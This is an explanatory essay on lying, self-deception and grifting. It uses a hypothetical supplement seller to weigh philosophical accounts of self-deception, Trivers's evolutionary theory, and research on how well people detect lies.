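# Do the Most Effective Grifters Believe Their Own Claims? Self-Deception and Lying in Advocacy

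## Lies, honest mistakes and self-deception

A grifter is someone who gains money, status or influence by promoting false or unsupported claims. People apply the word to sellers of health supplements, investment promoters and political commentators, and they usually mean that the person is lying. Others think the most persuasive and most damaging grifters are sincere. On this view, they stood to gain from a claim before they had good reason to believe it, and that interest shaped their belief. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have each studied parts of the question, and the answer depends largely on what counts as lying, being wrong and deceiving oneself.

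A hypothetical woman sells herbal capsules online for $40 a bottle and tells her customers that the capsules relieve arthritis, which is false. The four versions of her below differ only in her state of mind.

A woman who makes a false claim to sell capsules may be lying, indifferent to the truth, deceiving herself or mistaken. If she is lying, she might have paid for a small trial, found no effect, and hidden the results. If she is indifferent, she might never have looked for a trial, caring only that the claim sells capsules. If she is deceiving herself, she might have wanted the claim to be true because she had left a job and put her savings into the stock. When the trial found no effect, she decided that the dose had been too low. She now rereads letters from happy customers, skims the complaints, and takes the capsules herself. If she is mistaken, she might have relied on a published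 trial that looked sound but contained a data error the reviewers had missed, and she would stop selling the capsules if someone showed her the correction.

All four are grifters under the definition above, which leaves open what the person knows. Dictionary definitions are narrower. Merriam-Webster's *grift* means to obtain money or property "illicitly (as in a confidence game)", and a usage note adds "cleverness or deceit", with the pickpocket among its examples. The American Heritage Dictionary's *grift* is "money made dishonestly, as in a swindle". Where the law lets companies sell capsules on vague health claims, some of the four sellers might not fit either entry. In everyday use, the word has less to do with breaking the law and more to do with lying. Jonathan Jarry, in the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Con Artists or True Believers?*, complains that podcasters and YouTubers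 now call anyone who sells a product without good evidence a lying grifter, without checking the seller's motive. Some sellers do lie. Belle Gibson, an Australian wellness influencer, pretended to have several cancers and made more than a million Australian dollars from an app and a book. But Jarry argues that profit alone is poor evidence of a lie, since someone who truly believed in a remedy would also want to make a living from it.

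### What makes a statement a lie

A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to get someone else to believe it. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) reports that the definition most widely accepted among philosophers is very close to this one. The definition does not require the statement to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and by bad luck the comrade is there. The prisoner has lied, though he said something true. Likewise, a person who says that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, does not lie even if the enemy has none.

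So neither the mistaken seller nor the one who talked herself into her belief is lying. Each makes a sincere claim, meaning one the speaker believes when making it, whatever caused the belief. We therefore can't tell from a claim's sincerity how the speaker came to believe it.

The indifferent seller is harder to classify. One standard definition, from the philosopher Arnold Isenberg, makes a lie "a statement made by one who does not believe it". Her claim fits this definition because she has no belief about arthritis either way. It does not fit the stricter definition, which requires her to believe that the statement is false. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who made this indifference to truth a subject in its own right, put it in a separate category from lying. Her claim is insincere whether or not it counts as a lie.

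People can also mislead others on purpose without lying. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill for two weeks. He has been ill, but she went out with him last night. Mary has said nothing untrue, so on the usual definition she has not lied. A seller does the same if she answers a question about trials by saying that thousands of customers have reordered. Silence is not a lie on that definition either, so a seller who hides an unfavourable trial could mislead everyone without saying anything false. Knowing dishonesty includes lying and any other deliberate misleading, such as hiding facts one knows to matter.

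### How people can deceive themselves

The seller who explained away her trial used what psychologists call motivated reasoning. She searched for, weighed and remembered evidence in ways that favoured the conclusion she wanted. The result is self-deception when this reasoning leads a person to a false belief that she holds against evidence she has or could easily get. Philosophers long took the term literally, as a lie in which one person is both the liar and the person lied to, but this comparison creates problems.

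If I deceive you about the capsules, I know that they fail and you believe that they work. If I deceive myself in the same way, I must both know that they fail and believe that they work. This is the static puzzle, which concerns the self-deceiver's state of mind. The dynamic puzzle concerns how anyone could get into that state. Deceiving you takes a plan that I hide from you, and I can hardly hide a plan from myself while I carry it out. A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible. Most have tried to solve the puzzles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sorts their answers into two broad groups.

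One group of theories still models self-deception on lying to another person, and does so by dividing the mind. Some versions divide it across time. An official who has broken the law might destroy the records, plant false diary entries, forget that she did so, and a year later sincerely conclude from her own forgeries that she is innocent. This involves no contradiction, because she plants the lie and believes it at different times. Other versions divide the mind at a single moment. Amélie Rorty proposed something like a semi-independent agent inside the person, with its own beliefs and intentions. Donald Davidson proposed only a boundary that keeps conflicting attitudes apart.

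These answers remove the paradox, but both have problems. Elaborate forgery followed by forgetting looks little like ordinary self-deception, in which an author reads a damning referee's report and, even while reading it, remains convinced that the article is excellent. A hidden inner agent is a lot to assume to explain a common human failing.

The philosopher Alfred Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, rejects the comparison between self-deception and lying. "Deceive" has a weaker sense in which it means only to cause a false belief. Mele once told his son that some keys were on the desk, wrongly believing it himself, and so deceived the boy in this sense without intending to. A wish that biases how people handle evidence is enough for them to deceive themselves in the same way.

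Mele describes four ways this happens. A wish can make someone dismiss evidence that she would otherwise accept, as the seller did when she blamed the dose. It can also make contrary evidence look like support. A student in love with a classmate hears that she has a boyfriend and concludes that she is playing hard to get. Similarly, a seller might tell a customer whose pain got worse that the capsules are "drawing it out". People can also give less attention to whatever is unpleasant to think about. Finally, they can search out obscure support while missing obvious counter-evidence, like a historian who hopes that Plato shared her views and consults the commentaries most likely to agree. None of this requires a person to know the truth or plan to avoid it.

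Mele's best evidence is an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She gave 75 women and 86 men an article warning that caffeine endangered women by causing a breast disease associated in its advanced stages with cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the link less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced than light ones. When Kunda described a milder danger, the gap between the two groups of women disappeared. Since the women had all read the same text, the most likely explanation is that the threat made some of them harder to persuade. Nothing in the result suggests that these women first accepted the warning and then tried to stop believing it.

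Mele uses cases like these to draw up four conditions that are together sufficient for self-deception. The belief is false. The person's motives biased how she handled the relevant evidence. That biased handling caused the belief by a normal route, not through a freak accident. The evidence she had at the time favoured the opposite conclusion. Mele does not treat the last condition as necessary, since a person can search so selectively that she never finds the contrary evidence. The seller who blamed the dose meets all four conditions, while the mistaken seller meets only the first. The conditions therefore give a usable way to distinguish self-deception from honest error, based on how the belief came about, which a listener who hears only the claim cannot see.

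Defenders of the older model have tried to show by experiment that people do hold contradictory beliefs. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim played recordings of voices to volunteers and found that some who wrongly denied hearing their own voice still showed the bodily responses, such as changes in skin conductance, that go with recognising it. Mele replies that a bodily response is not a belief, and that another team found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances. His reply seems right, but it shows only that the experiment fails to establish contradictory beliefs, not that nobody holds them.

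One difficulty for Mele's account is that people do not believe everything they would like to believe, so a wish cannot be the whole explanation. José Luis Bermúdez has argued that an intention to acquire the belief would better explain why bias occurs in one case and not another. Mele answers that bias depends on what a person stands to lose by being wrong. Someone who loves a certain chocolate will be slow to accept that exploited farmers grow the cocoa, but if he works for a fair-trade organisation and would lose his credibility by eating it, he will look much harder at the evidence. By the same reasoning, the seller may be slow to accept that her capsules don't work, because her customers would bear most of the harm if they fail, while she would bear all the loss if she wrongly gave up on them.

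Critics also point to people whose behaviour suggests that they partly know better, like the student who insists that she is doing well in biology but never opens an email from her teacher. Mele thinks a suspicion is enough to explain this, since the student believes she is doing well but also thinks there is a fair chance that she is not. Christian Perring (1997), in *Direct, fully intentional self-deception is also real*, objects more bluntly that people sometimes avoid the evidence knowing that they are putting peace of mind ahead of the truth. Some philosophers would call this wilful ignorance, since a person who admits to herself what she is doing has no false picture of herself. Whatever the right name for it, it surely happens, and a plausible example is a seller who decides not to commission a trial because she would rather not know. She is a difficult case between the seller with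 the drawer and the one who blamed the dose.

None of this requires belief to be all or nothing. Mele counts someone as believing a claim if she thinks it more likely than not, so a seller who is 55 per cent confident is as sincere as one who is 99 per cent confident, and both may talk to customers as though they were certain. Other philosophers hold that in some cases there is no fact about whether the person believes the claim. Anyone counting the believers among real grifters will have to decide how to classify such cases.

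### Three claims that often travel together

The thesis that the best grifters are sincere usually arrives as a single idea. It contains at least three, and each can be true while the others are false:

- Sincere believers persuade better than liars do.
- Sincere believers are more common than liars among people who mislead others.
- Sincere believers do more harm.

The commentator's newsletter *Grifters and Value Destruction* says that grifters "often believe (or half-believe) the tales they spin" and that this makes them more convincing. A passage in Farnam Street's *none of us really likes honesty* says that deception works best when the deceiver is also deceived, and that this is why incompetent leaders who believe their own talk are so dangerous. The claim that self-deception makes people more persuasive has the most developed theory behind it, the biologist Robert Trivers's proposal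 that self-deception evolved because it hides the signs of lying. Even if Trivers is right, it does not follow that grifters often believe their claims or that self-deception makes leaders more dangerous.

To learn whether the most effective grifters believe their claims, one needs to know both how much belief helps and how many grifters believed to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of 1,000 supplement sellers are liars and 100 are believers, and that belief doubles a seller's chance of building a large following, from 10 per cent to 20. Then 90 liars and 20 believers build one, so more than four-fifths of the most successful sellers are lying even though belief is a great advantage. Now suppose instead that 900 are believers and 100 are liars, and that everyone has a 10 per cent chance. Then 90 believers and ten liars succeed, so nine in ten of the most successful sellers are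 sincere even though sincerity did not help them.

Harm also depends on what the person sells, how long she sells it, and whether anyone can talk her out of it. A liar who sells a fake cancer cure for a month can do more damage than someone who sincerely sells useless capsules for an entire career.

### Why sincerity is not enough for a listener

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists both lying and error among the reasons a hearer might hesitate to take a speaker's word. Evidence that the speaker is sincere addresses only the first. In the essay *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), Zack M. Davis gives the example of a green apple that you tell me is red. I end up with the same false belief whether you lied or were wearing rose-coloured glasses, because in both cases your report did not depend on the apple's colour. The third seller's report likewise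 does not depend on whether the capsules work. She recommends them although the trial went badly, and she would also have recommended them if it had gone well.

Davis thinks the difference matters mainly because a biased person will often yield to a good enough argument, while a liar keeps lying until caught. He gives no data for this observation, which fits the mistaken seller much better than the self-deceived one, who has already heard a good argument against her capsules and found a way to dismiss it.

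Critics who misjudge the seller's state of mind also make her case easier. "We can't expose lies that don't exist," Jarry writes. If critics accuse her of lying and she can show that she takes the capsules every morning and gives them to her mother, she has answered the charge, and some customers will take that as proof that the capsules work.

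## The case that sincere belief makes a deceiver stronger

The theory that believers persuade better began with a sentence in Robert Trivers's foreword to Richard Dawkins's 1976 book *The Selfish Gene*. Trivers reasoned that since animals often deceive one another, natural selection should favour animals that can spot deception. That should in turn favour some self-deception, because an animal unaware of its own motives can't give them away "by the subtle signs of self-knowledge". The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, wrote that the sentence might have "the highest ratio of profundity to words" in the history of the social sciences.

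According to the hypothesis of strategic self-deception, people deceive themselves because it helps them persuade or deceive others. Trivers was a theorist and did not test the idea for decades. According to Scientific American, he began only after he met the psychologist William von Hippel. Few psychologists knew of the idea, and most thought self-esteem or motivation was enough to explain why people flatter themselves. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) set out the full version in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with replies from other researchers, including Pinker.

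The theory needs one mind to be both deceiver and deceived. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, Trivers (2000) proposes that a person stores true and false information at the same time, with the truth mostly in the unconscious. Other people see the conscious mind first, so Trivers calls it, in part, "a social front". This is a version of the divided mind that Mele thought unnecessary. Von Hippel and Trivers defend it by pointing to ways mental processes can operate separately, as when someone holds one attitude consciously and another unconsciously.

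### What a deceiver gains by believing

Someone who believes a claim does not show the signs of lying. Trivers writes that if he were lying to you about something you cared about, you could watch his eyes, listen to his voice and feel for sweat on his palms. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* quotes him on three kinds of sign. Liars are nervous, because people who catch them may turn on them. They try to control the nervousness, which can make them seem rehearsed. They also carry a cognitive load, because they must hold back the truth while inventing something plausible. Most sellers and customers rarely meet, and Trivers expects these signs to matter most between such people, since they don't know how the other person normally behaves.

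Believing also spares the speaker the mental work of hiding the truth. The capsule seller who hid her trial has to remember what she told each customer and avoid hinting at the result. The seller who decided the dose was too low can say whatever comes to mind, which leaves her more attention for the customer.

If the falsehood comes out, a believer can expect a milder punishment. Trivers illustrates this with his own habit of petty theft. For at least 40 years he pocketed other people's pens, lighters and chalk without noticing, and he once took a Jamaican school principal's keys off the desk between them. If anyone challenged him, he could act surprised and say with confidence that he had never meant to do it. Likewise, a seller whose customers find out about the failed trial can say she sincerely believed the dose was to blame, and some customers who would not forgive a lie will forgive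 a mistake.

The last benefit is confidence. People who overrate themselves or what they are selling show more confidence than the facts warrant, and von Hippel and Trivers argue that this brings many social advantages. Overrating oneself is common. Trivers cites surveys in which 80 per cent of American high school seniors rated their leadership ability above average and 94 per cent of professors put themselves in the top half of their profession. Those figures don't show that anyone else was convinced, which would have to be tested in experiments on confidence and persuasion.

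All four benefits come from sincerity, which doesn't require self-deception. The seller who relied on a published trial with a hidden data error is as relaxed and confident as a self-deceiver, because she has no lie to conceal either. But self-deception tends to bias a seller's mistakes in favour of whatever she is selling, while honest mistakes have no such bias. If Trivers is right, sincere false beliefs should be most common where people have an interest in persuading others.

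### What the false belief costs

The disadvantage of believing a falsehood is that the deceiver also acts on it. Trivers describes the general drawback of self-deception as a misapprehension of reality. In a summary of his work for the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, where he spent a year as a fellow, he called hiding reality from oneself "a dangerous game".

His main example is the crash of Air Florida Flight 90, which he analysed with Huey Newton, co-founder of the Black Panther Party. During take-off the co-pilot, who was flying the plane, said repeatedly that the instrument readings did not fit together, while there was still time to stop. The pilot spoke once, to explain the readings away. Before take-off, the co-pilot had described the snow on the wings in detail and worried about how long ago they had been de-iced, while the pilot played the snow down. Trivers suggests that the pilot's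 overconfidence may have served him well in many minor situations before it led to his death.

Self-deception can still benefit the deceiver on average if its gains in persuasion exceed its losses. Suppose the capsule seller pitches to 1,000 people and convinces 200 if she is lying and 250 if she believes her claims. At $40 a bottle, belief earns her an extra $2,000. If it also leads her to waste $500 treating her own sore knees with capsules, she is $1,500 ahead, and further ahead if a liar would have had to pay off angry customers. If it leads her to spend $5,000 on stock she can't sell, she would have done better to lie. In natural selection, the gains and losses are in surviving offspring and relatives instead of dollars, but the comparison has the same form.

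In this calculation, only losses to the believer or her relatives count against the trait. Customers' losses count only if they lead to refunds or ruin her reputation. Self-deception should therefore benefit people most when their errors hurt somebody else, and it could spread even while harming the population as a whole.

### Why a believer's case can look stronger than it is

Belief also makes people work harder to persuade others. A critic of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, calls the resulting imbalance a motivation gap and illustrates it with an imaginary man named Dave, who has never thought about whether God exists. Two men knock on his door with glossy brochures and well-prepared arguments for Christianity. Dave is impressed, but he waits for atheists to come and make their case, and none do. On the largest atheist forum he can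 find, he sees bad memes, insults, complaints about parents and a few real arguments. He takes those arguments to the preachers, who have a rebuttal to each one, and concludes that God is probably real.

The essayist, an atheist, thinks Dave is wrong about God but criticises only the way he reached his conclusion. Someone who thinks unbelievers may suffer for eternity has an excellent reason to knock on doors, print brochures and train speakers, while someone who doesn't believe in God has no particular reason to campaign. The atheists who do campaign mostly have some other motive, such as bitterness about a religious upbringing, so they are angrier and less careful than the typical atheist. The quality of each side's case therefore depends heavily on who bothered to make it.

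The essay is mainly about the debate over whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. People who think this is possible have good reason to organise. When the essay appeared, their field had roughly half a billion dollars in funding and hundreds of full-time staff. Most people who find the argument unconvincing read an article or two and move on, and there was almost no money for careful rebuttals.

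The more motivated side can still be right. The people who warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer cared more than those who dismissed the danger, and they were right. The gap in motivation also doesn't always favour believers. In the climate debate, carbon taxes and lost profits gave the other side a reason to campaign too, and brought it voters, party machinery and money from fossil fuel companies. Dave's mistake was to compare the two cases without allowing for the effort behind each.

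The argument helps explain why a false claim can seem to win a debate, but it does less to show that believers are more persuasive than liars. A seller who makes $40 a bottle has a strong reason to prepare good answers even if she knows the capsules are useless, while her critics earn nothing by refuting her. Belief matters more when there is no money in the cause, because the work then depends on volunteers, and few people will give up their weekends for a claim they know to be false.

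### Why a sincere advocate might do more harm

A liar knows the truth, and that knowledge can restrain her. Suppose a customer plans to give up her prescribed arthritis medicine and tells the seller who hid her trial. The seller knows the capsules can't replace the medicine, so she can see the danger. She might warn the customer out of conscience or fear of a lawsuit, or she might say nothing. The seller who blamed the dose can't see the danger and may congratulate the customer on her decision.

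An organisation can lose this brake too. Trivers cites the physicist Richard Feynman's analysis of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the 1960s NASA had the public's full support for reaching the moon, and its engineers could build the spacecraft from the bottom up, trying several alternatives at each step. Afterwards it had a $5 billion bureaucracy and no comparable task. It had to sell Congress a reusable shuttle that looked cheap but turned out to cost more than building a new vehicle each time. On Feynman's account, the need to persuade outsiders left NASA's top managers unwilling to hear the facts about safety.

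Trivers admits that such evidence is "not yet scientific", because people study disasters in retrospect and nobody investigates the flights on which an overconfident pilot landed safely. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a manager had stopped believing in a danger or knew about it and kept quiet, and only the first would be self-deception.

The brake is also only as strong as the liar's conscience or fear of getting caught. Someone who has neither will sell a dangerous product as readily as a believer would. The argument therefore works best for sellers who are somewhat dishonest but wouldn't seriously hurt people, and it is unclear how many grifters fit that description.

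Sincere advocates may also find it easier to recruit honest help. A liar who hires staff must either deceive them too or let them in on the secret, which gives each of them the power to expose her. A believer can show her recruits everything she finds convincing, and they can repeat it with a clear conscience. But successful liars gain honest allies too, since any customer they fool may recommend the product. A company with thousands of sincere sellers might have a founder who knows that the product is worthless.

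The last argument is that protecting a belief damages a person's reasoning in general. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Dark Side Epistemology* that facts are connected, so one falsehood needs others to support it. To argue plausibly that humans were designed, a creationist would have to misdescribe the retina, the brain and the way proteins hold together. It is easier to misdescribe the theory of evolution, and then, when biologists object, to misdescribe what scientists mean when they call something a "theory" or say they are not absolutely certain. The falsehoods spread from particular facts to general laws, and then to the rules for deciding what is true.

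Yudkowsky thinks the same thing happens inside one person's head. A man believes there is a dragon in his garage. When someone asks for evidence, he replies that beliefs about dragons don't need any. When they explain that a map drawn without looking at the streets will almost certainly be wrong, he answers that "almost certainly" leaves a chance, so he may go on believing. Each reply protects his belief by giving up a rule he needs for everything else.

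The capsule seller can give similar replies, such as that every body is different or that clinical trials can't measure a natural remedy. A customer who believes her about the capsules wastes $40, but one who also accepts her view of trials loses the best way of checking any other medicine, and may pass that view on to people who have never heard of the capsules. Yudkowsky suspects that most people who repeat such maxims are "more duped than duplicitous".

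This is a plausible account of how bad standards of evidence spread, though Yudkowsky supports it with examples and no data. It is weaker as a comparison between believers and liars, because he says the pressure is the same whether people are lying to others or to themselves. A lying seller can tell customers that trials are worthless just as well as a sincere one, but she can still check the trial results before she takes a medicine herself. The sincere seller has damaged her own judgement along with her customers', which makes it harder for anyone to talk her out of her mistake.

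### Whether self-deception evolved for deceiving others

Even if self-deceivers persuade better, self-deception may not have evolved for that purpose, since a trait can have a useful effect that played no part in its origin. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception* that self-deception is a by-product. He borrows the term "spandrel" from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who took it from architecture, where it refers to the tapering triangular surfaces between the rounded arches that support a dome. These surfaces result from the shape of the building, whether or not the architect wanted them.

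Van Leeuwen traces self-deception to habits of mind that are useful for other reasons. People avoid discomfort, attend to evidence selectively, keep most of their beliefs when one odd fact turns up, prefer simple explanations, and know that holding some beliefs helps make them true. These habits are enough to explain the seller who blamed the dose. One bad trial seems to her too little to overturn everything she thinks about the capsules, and admitting that they fail would mean rethinking her judgement and her decision to leave her job. She deceives herself without any mechanism that evolved for deceiving customers, and selection could not easily have removed her capacity for self-deception without damaging habits she needs.

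He also argues that Trivers's explanation fails on its own terms. Suppose an early human knows there is food by the river and wants to keep it for himself. If he lies and says there is none, he gets all of it. If he first convinces himself there is none, he goes hungry, when honesty would have left him half. To be useful, self-deception would have to start during the conversation and end before he needed to eat. And if early humans varied enough for selection to act on the difference, it should have favored people who could lie well without fooling themselves.

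Trivers's idea that the truth survives in the unconscious offers a partial reply. He describes wanting to visit a place but being unable to justify the cost of getting there, then jumping at a chance to go somewhere nearby and thinking of the short extra trip only after he arrives. The man at the river might similarly find some innocent reason to stroll along the bank. This is ingenious, but it requires a hidden mind that tracks the truth and steers behaviour by it, which is a lot to assume. A simpler reply is that food is an unusually bad case for the theory. Someone with a false belief about food misses his dinner, while a false belief about his own talents, his motives or the merits of his capsules may do him very little harm.

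Van Leeuwen's other evidence is harder to answer. If self-deception exists to help people lie, it should appear mostly where lying is useful. Yet a nervous quarterback may calm himself down by convincing himself that his coach won't be angry if he plays badly, with no wish to persuade anyone else. Self-deceivers are often the only people who believe their own story. In a study at the University of Waterloo, for example, students predicted the future of their romantic relationships less accurately than their roommates and parents did. Van Leeuwen presents his own account as a conjecture, and allows that self-deception might have begun as a by-product and then lasted because it was useful.

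A rival explanation is that self-deception makes people feel better. The psychologist Shelley Taylor found that people with a healthy mood tend to hold overly optimistic beliefs about themselves, while depressed people judge their situations more accurately. Trivers accepts feeling better as a separate benefit that doesn't depend on deceiving anyone else. Van Leeuwen suspects the reverse, that being cheerful leads people to form more optimistic beliefs. Telling an optimist that she is only an average driver will disappoint her for a while, but it is unlikely to change her outlook.

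Pinker defends Trivers against another rival explanation, that self-deception keeps people motivated by making them optimistic. Suppose a venture is worth trying at its actual 35 per cent chance of success. A mind that acts only when it thinks the chance is above 50 per cent could get itself to try by imagining a chance of 70 per cent, but it would be simpler to estimate 35 per cent correctly and act on anything above 30. A false belief also corrupts every other decision that depends on it. If someone who always dresses too warmly makes his thermometer read five degrees too high, he will one day see 35 degrees when it is really 30, leave his potted plants outside and lose them to the frost. He should instead lower the temperature at which he puts on a sweater, which affects only that decision.

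An audience changes the calculation because other people react to the confidence they see, so Pinker thinks the theory works only when there is someone to deceive. His argument against the motivation theory assumes that the odds stay fixed, but they may not. Someone who has to jump a ditch may need to believe he can do it, and in that case the belief itself improves his chances.

Pinker defends Trivers's theory, but he counts a case as self-deception only if the person holds both an accurate picture and a false one, and the part of the mind with the accurate picture controls what the other part learns. Someone who has merely weighed the evidence badly, as in Mele's account, is biased, and Pinker thinks the theory adds nothing to the explanation. Many sincere grifters may be like this. They would still have the advantages of sincerity, but they would not be evidence for Trivers's account of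 where that sincerity came from.

Proof that self-deception evolved for deceiving others also wouldn't show that it helps grifters today. Trivers describes signs of deception that a person can see and hear at close range. A customer reading a web page can't check the seller's palms for sweat, and people are poor at spotting lies even face to face.

In *Protesting too much*, a reply to von Hippel and Trivers, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that the pair neglect the moral discomfort of lying. If lying feels wrong, believing the claim spares the speaker some guilt, which would be a reason to believe it even if no listener could catch her out. They also question whether self-deceivers sound credible. On their account, people's statements are partly signals to themselves about who they are, which would explain why some self-deceivers repeat their convictions like a ritual and why what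 they say often differs from what they think. A seller who keeps insisting that she has never doubted her capsules may be trying to convince herself, and a customer who notices the repetition could become suspicious.

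## The case that deliberate liars do as well or better

Trivers's theory assumes that listeners can spot a liar. If customers could tell from the capsule seller's face and voice that she had hidden a failed trial, she would sell far more by believing in her capsules. If they can't tell, belief gains her little, and she still suffers the consequences of acting on a falsehood. Psychologists have tested how well people tell lies from truths and found that they generally do it poorly.

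### How often listeners spot a lie

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled the English-language experiments they could find on how well people can tell lies from the truth. The 206 documents covered 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, about 40 people judged whether each of 16 short messages was a lie or the truth. Each message came from a different stranger, and half were lies. The judges had no polygraph, no training and no way to check the facts. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

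The judges recognised 61 per cent of the true statements but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe whatever they heard. They therefore believed liars 53 per cent of the time, which suggests that a liar who came to believe her own story would be believed roughly 8 percentage points more often. The real gain may be smaller, since these judges knew that some of the speakers were lying, and customers usually aren't looking for lies.

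Bond and DePaulo warn against dismissing people's ability to detect lies altogether. The gap between judges' verdicts on truths and on lies, relative to how much judges differed from one another, was larger than most effects that social psychologists study, but largely because judges differ so little. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes the pair's follow-up work on individual scores. The best judge was right about 75 per cent of the time, no more than lucky guessing would produce among so many people. Experience doesn't seem to help either. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists did no better than students, and that confident judges were no more accurate than hesitant ones.

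One reason is that liars give off few signs. Researchers have examined 158 behaviours as possible clues to lying and found that most have no link with it and the rest have only weak ones. Yet people everywhere think liars avoid eye contact (Levine 2018), a belief the research does not support. In *The Confidence Game*, her book about con artists, the psychologist and writer Maria Konnikova (2016) describes a survey in 58 countries in which two-thirds of the answers mentioned avoiding eye contact.

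Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine liars as tormented by guilt, but that most liars find their own lies easy to excuse. Listeners who notice distress may be seeing only the fear of not being believed, which honest people feel too. A sincere seller who will lose her savings if the capsules don't sell may look shiftier than a liar with money in the bank. This is a problem for Trivers, who expected nervousness to give liars away.

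### Why people believe by default

In 2014 the communication scholar Timothy Levine proposed truth-default theory, which holds that listeners normally take in what a speaker says without considering whether he is honest. This is a sensible habit, because most people tell the truth unless the truth stands in the way of something they want, and a few prolific liars tell a large share of all lies.

A listener becomes suspicious only when something prompts her. She might see that the speaker has a motive to deceive, notice that his story contradicts itself or something she knows, hear a warning from someone else, or dislike his manner. If the prompt is strong enough, she looks for evidence. If she finds enough, she decides he is lying. Otherwise she usually goes back to believing him. The decisive evidence, such as a document or a confession, tends to come from outside the conversation, often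 much later.

Levine also thinks that most liars give nothing away, while a few are hopeless at it. Bond and DePaulo's figures are consistent with this. Their judges wrongly called 39 per cent of true statements lies. If one liar in eight was so clumsy that everyone saw through her, and the judges were only as suspicious of the other liars as they were of people telling the truth, they would have caught 47 per cent of the lies (0.39 × 7/8 + 1/8), as they did. The same number could arise if every liar gave away a little, so the match doesn't prove the theory. But if it is right, believing her own claims would help a clumsy liar a great deal but not the others. Clumsy liars are also unlikely to last long in a business that depends on lying, so the liars who build large audiences would mostly be people who had no need to deceive themselves.

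The theory also predicts that people judge honesty least accurately where liars are most common. If 90 per cent of statements are true, judges like Bond and DePaulo's will be right about 60 per cent of the time, because they recognise truths fairly well. If every statement is a lie, they will be right only 47 per cent of the time. Real customers may grow warier in a market known for fraud, but Bond and DePaulo point out that liars can choose where to operate and should prefer places where people are trusting.

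Listeners who have doubts may keep them to themselves. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences, especially if the accusation turns out to be wrong, and that this may be part of the reason people say they believe so much.

Everyone can see that a seller profits from the sale, so Levine's theory allows for more suspicion of a sales pitch than of ordinary talk. A seller might therefore benefit from proving her sincerity, but the usual proofs are easy to fake. For example, the seller who hid her trial can still take a capsule every morning in front of her customers.

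### Whether laboratory lies are too easy to tell

Von Hippel and Trivers had already addressed this evidence. They argued that most laboratory lies hardly matter to the liar, who therefore has little reason to be nervous. The listener is usually a stranger who doesn't know how the speaker normally behaves and often can't ask questions. For most of human history, people told their important lies to neighbours and relatives who had known them for years and could question them at length. Vrij (2011) replied in the same journal issue, in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, that Von Hippel and Trivers had offered no evidence that people are good at detecting lies and that their reasons for setting the experiments aside were unconvincing.

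Bond and DePaulo's data partly address each complaint. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges were slightly more accurate when the speakers cared more. Across the literature as a whole the advantage disappeared, with accuracy at 53 per cent for speakers without a special incentive and 54 per cent for those with one. Motivated speakers looked less honest whether or not they were lying. Judges who saw only silent video believed 54 per cent of unmotivated speakers and 47 per cent of motivated ones.

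People are slightly better at detecting lies when they are familiar with the speaker. In direct comparisons, judges who had seen the speaker before were right 56 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for judges who had not. But people give familiar speakers the benefit of the doubt, and the few studies of long-term acquaintances also found accuracy close to 50 per cent.

In 11 studies, people who talked with the speaker detected lies about as well as people who only watched, and were more inclined to think the speaker honest. However, these laboratory conversations were less probing than a determined cross-examination would be.

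The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker has also asked whether the laboratory results carry over to real life, and *Deception detection research*, a chapter on what the experiments mean for the philosophy of testimony, defends them. On the evidence so far, the conditions that von Hippel and Trivers cite in their reply raise the accuracy of lie detection by a few percentage points. The effect might be larger when all the conditions hold at once, as when a wife questions her husband for months about money he has gambled away, but few experiments resemble that. Their reply could therefore still be right about the small groups in which self-deception would have evolved. It applies much less to a modern grifter who addresses thousands of strangers through a screen, most of whom will never ask a question.

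Bond and DePaulo concede a more general weakness in the experiments. Outside the laboratory, people usually catch a lie days or months later, through physical evidence or other people, rather than by watching the liar. But this kind of evidence threatens a sincere seller just as much. If a hospital tests the capsules and finds no effect, it refutes both women's claims, although customers may treat the sincere woman more leniently afterwards.

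### What a liar keeps by knowing the truth

If believing a claim adds little to speakers' credibility, the harm a false belief does them matters more. Pinker made an exception to his thermometer argument against false beliefs only where there is an audience to deceive. If listeners detect almost no lies, that exception carries little weight, and speakers are better off knowing the facts.

The capsule seller who hid her trial knows what she has to hide, so she can refuse to supply a university that wants to test the product, settle quickly with a customer who has kept careful records, and avoid promising a result that an X-ray could disprove. The seller who blamed the dose does not know to take these precautions. If the university writes to her, she may send the capsules immediately and mention it in her newsletter. Similarly, tobacco companies that knew what the research on smoking showed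 could plan how to cast doubt on it.

A liar can also tell different people different things. She can promise customers a cure, tell a regulator that she sells a food supplement and makes no medical claims, and warn her sister not to invest. A sincere seller tends to repeat the same claim to everyone, including the regulator. Knowing the truth also helps an organisation say one thing in public and another in private, as Fox News presenters did over the Dominion voting machines.

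The liar can also plan her exit. She can see that complaints will eventually cause her trouble, keep her profits in cash and close the business before they do. The self-deceived seller expects sales to grow for as long as people have arthritis, so she puts her profits into more stock and still has a full warehouse when the bad publicity arrives.

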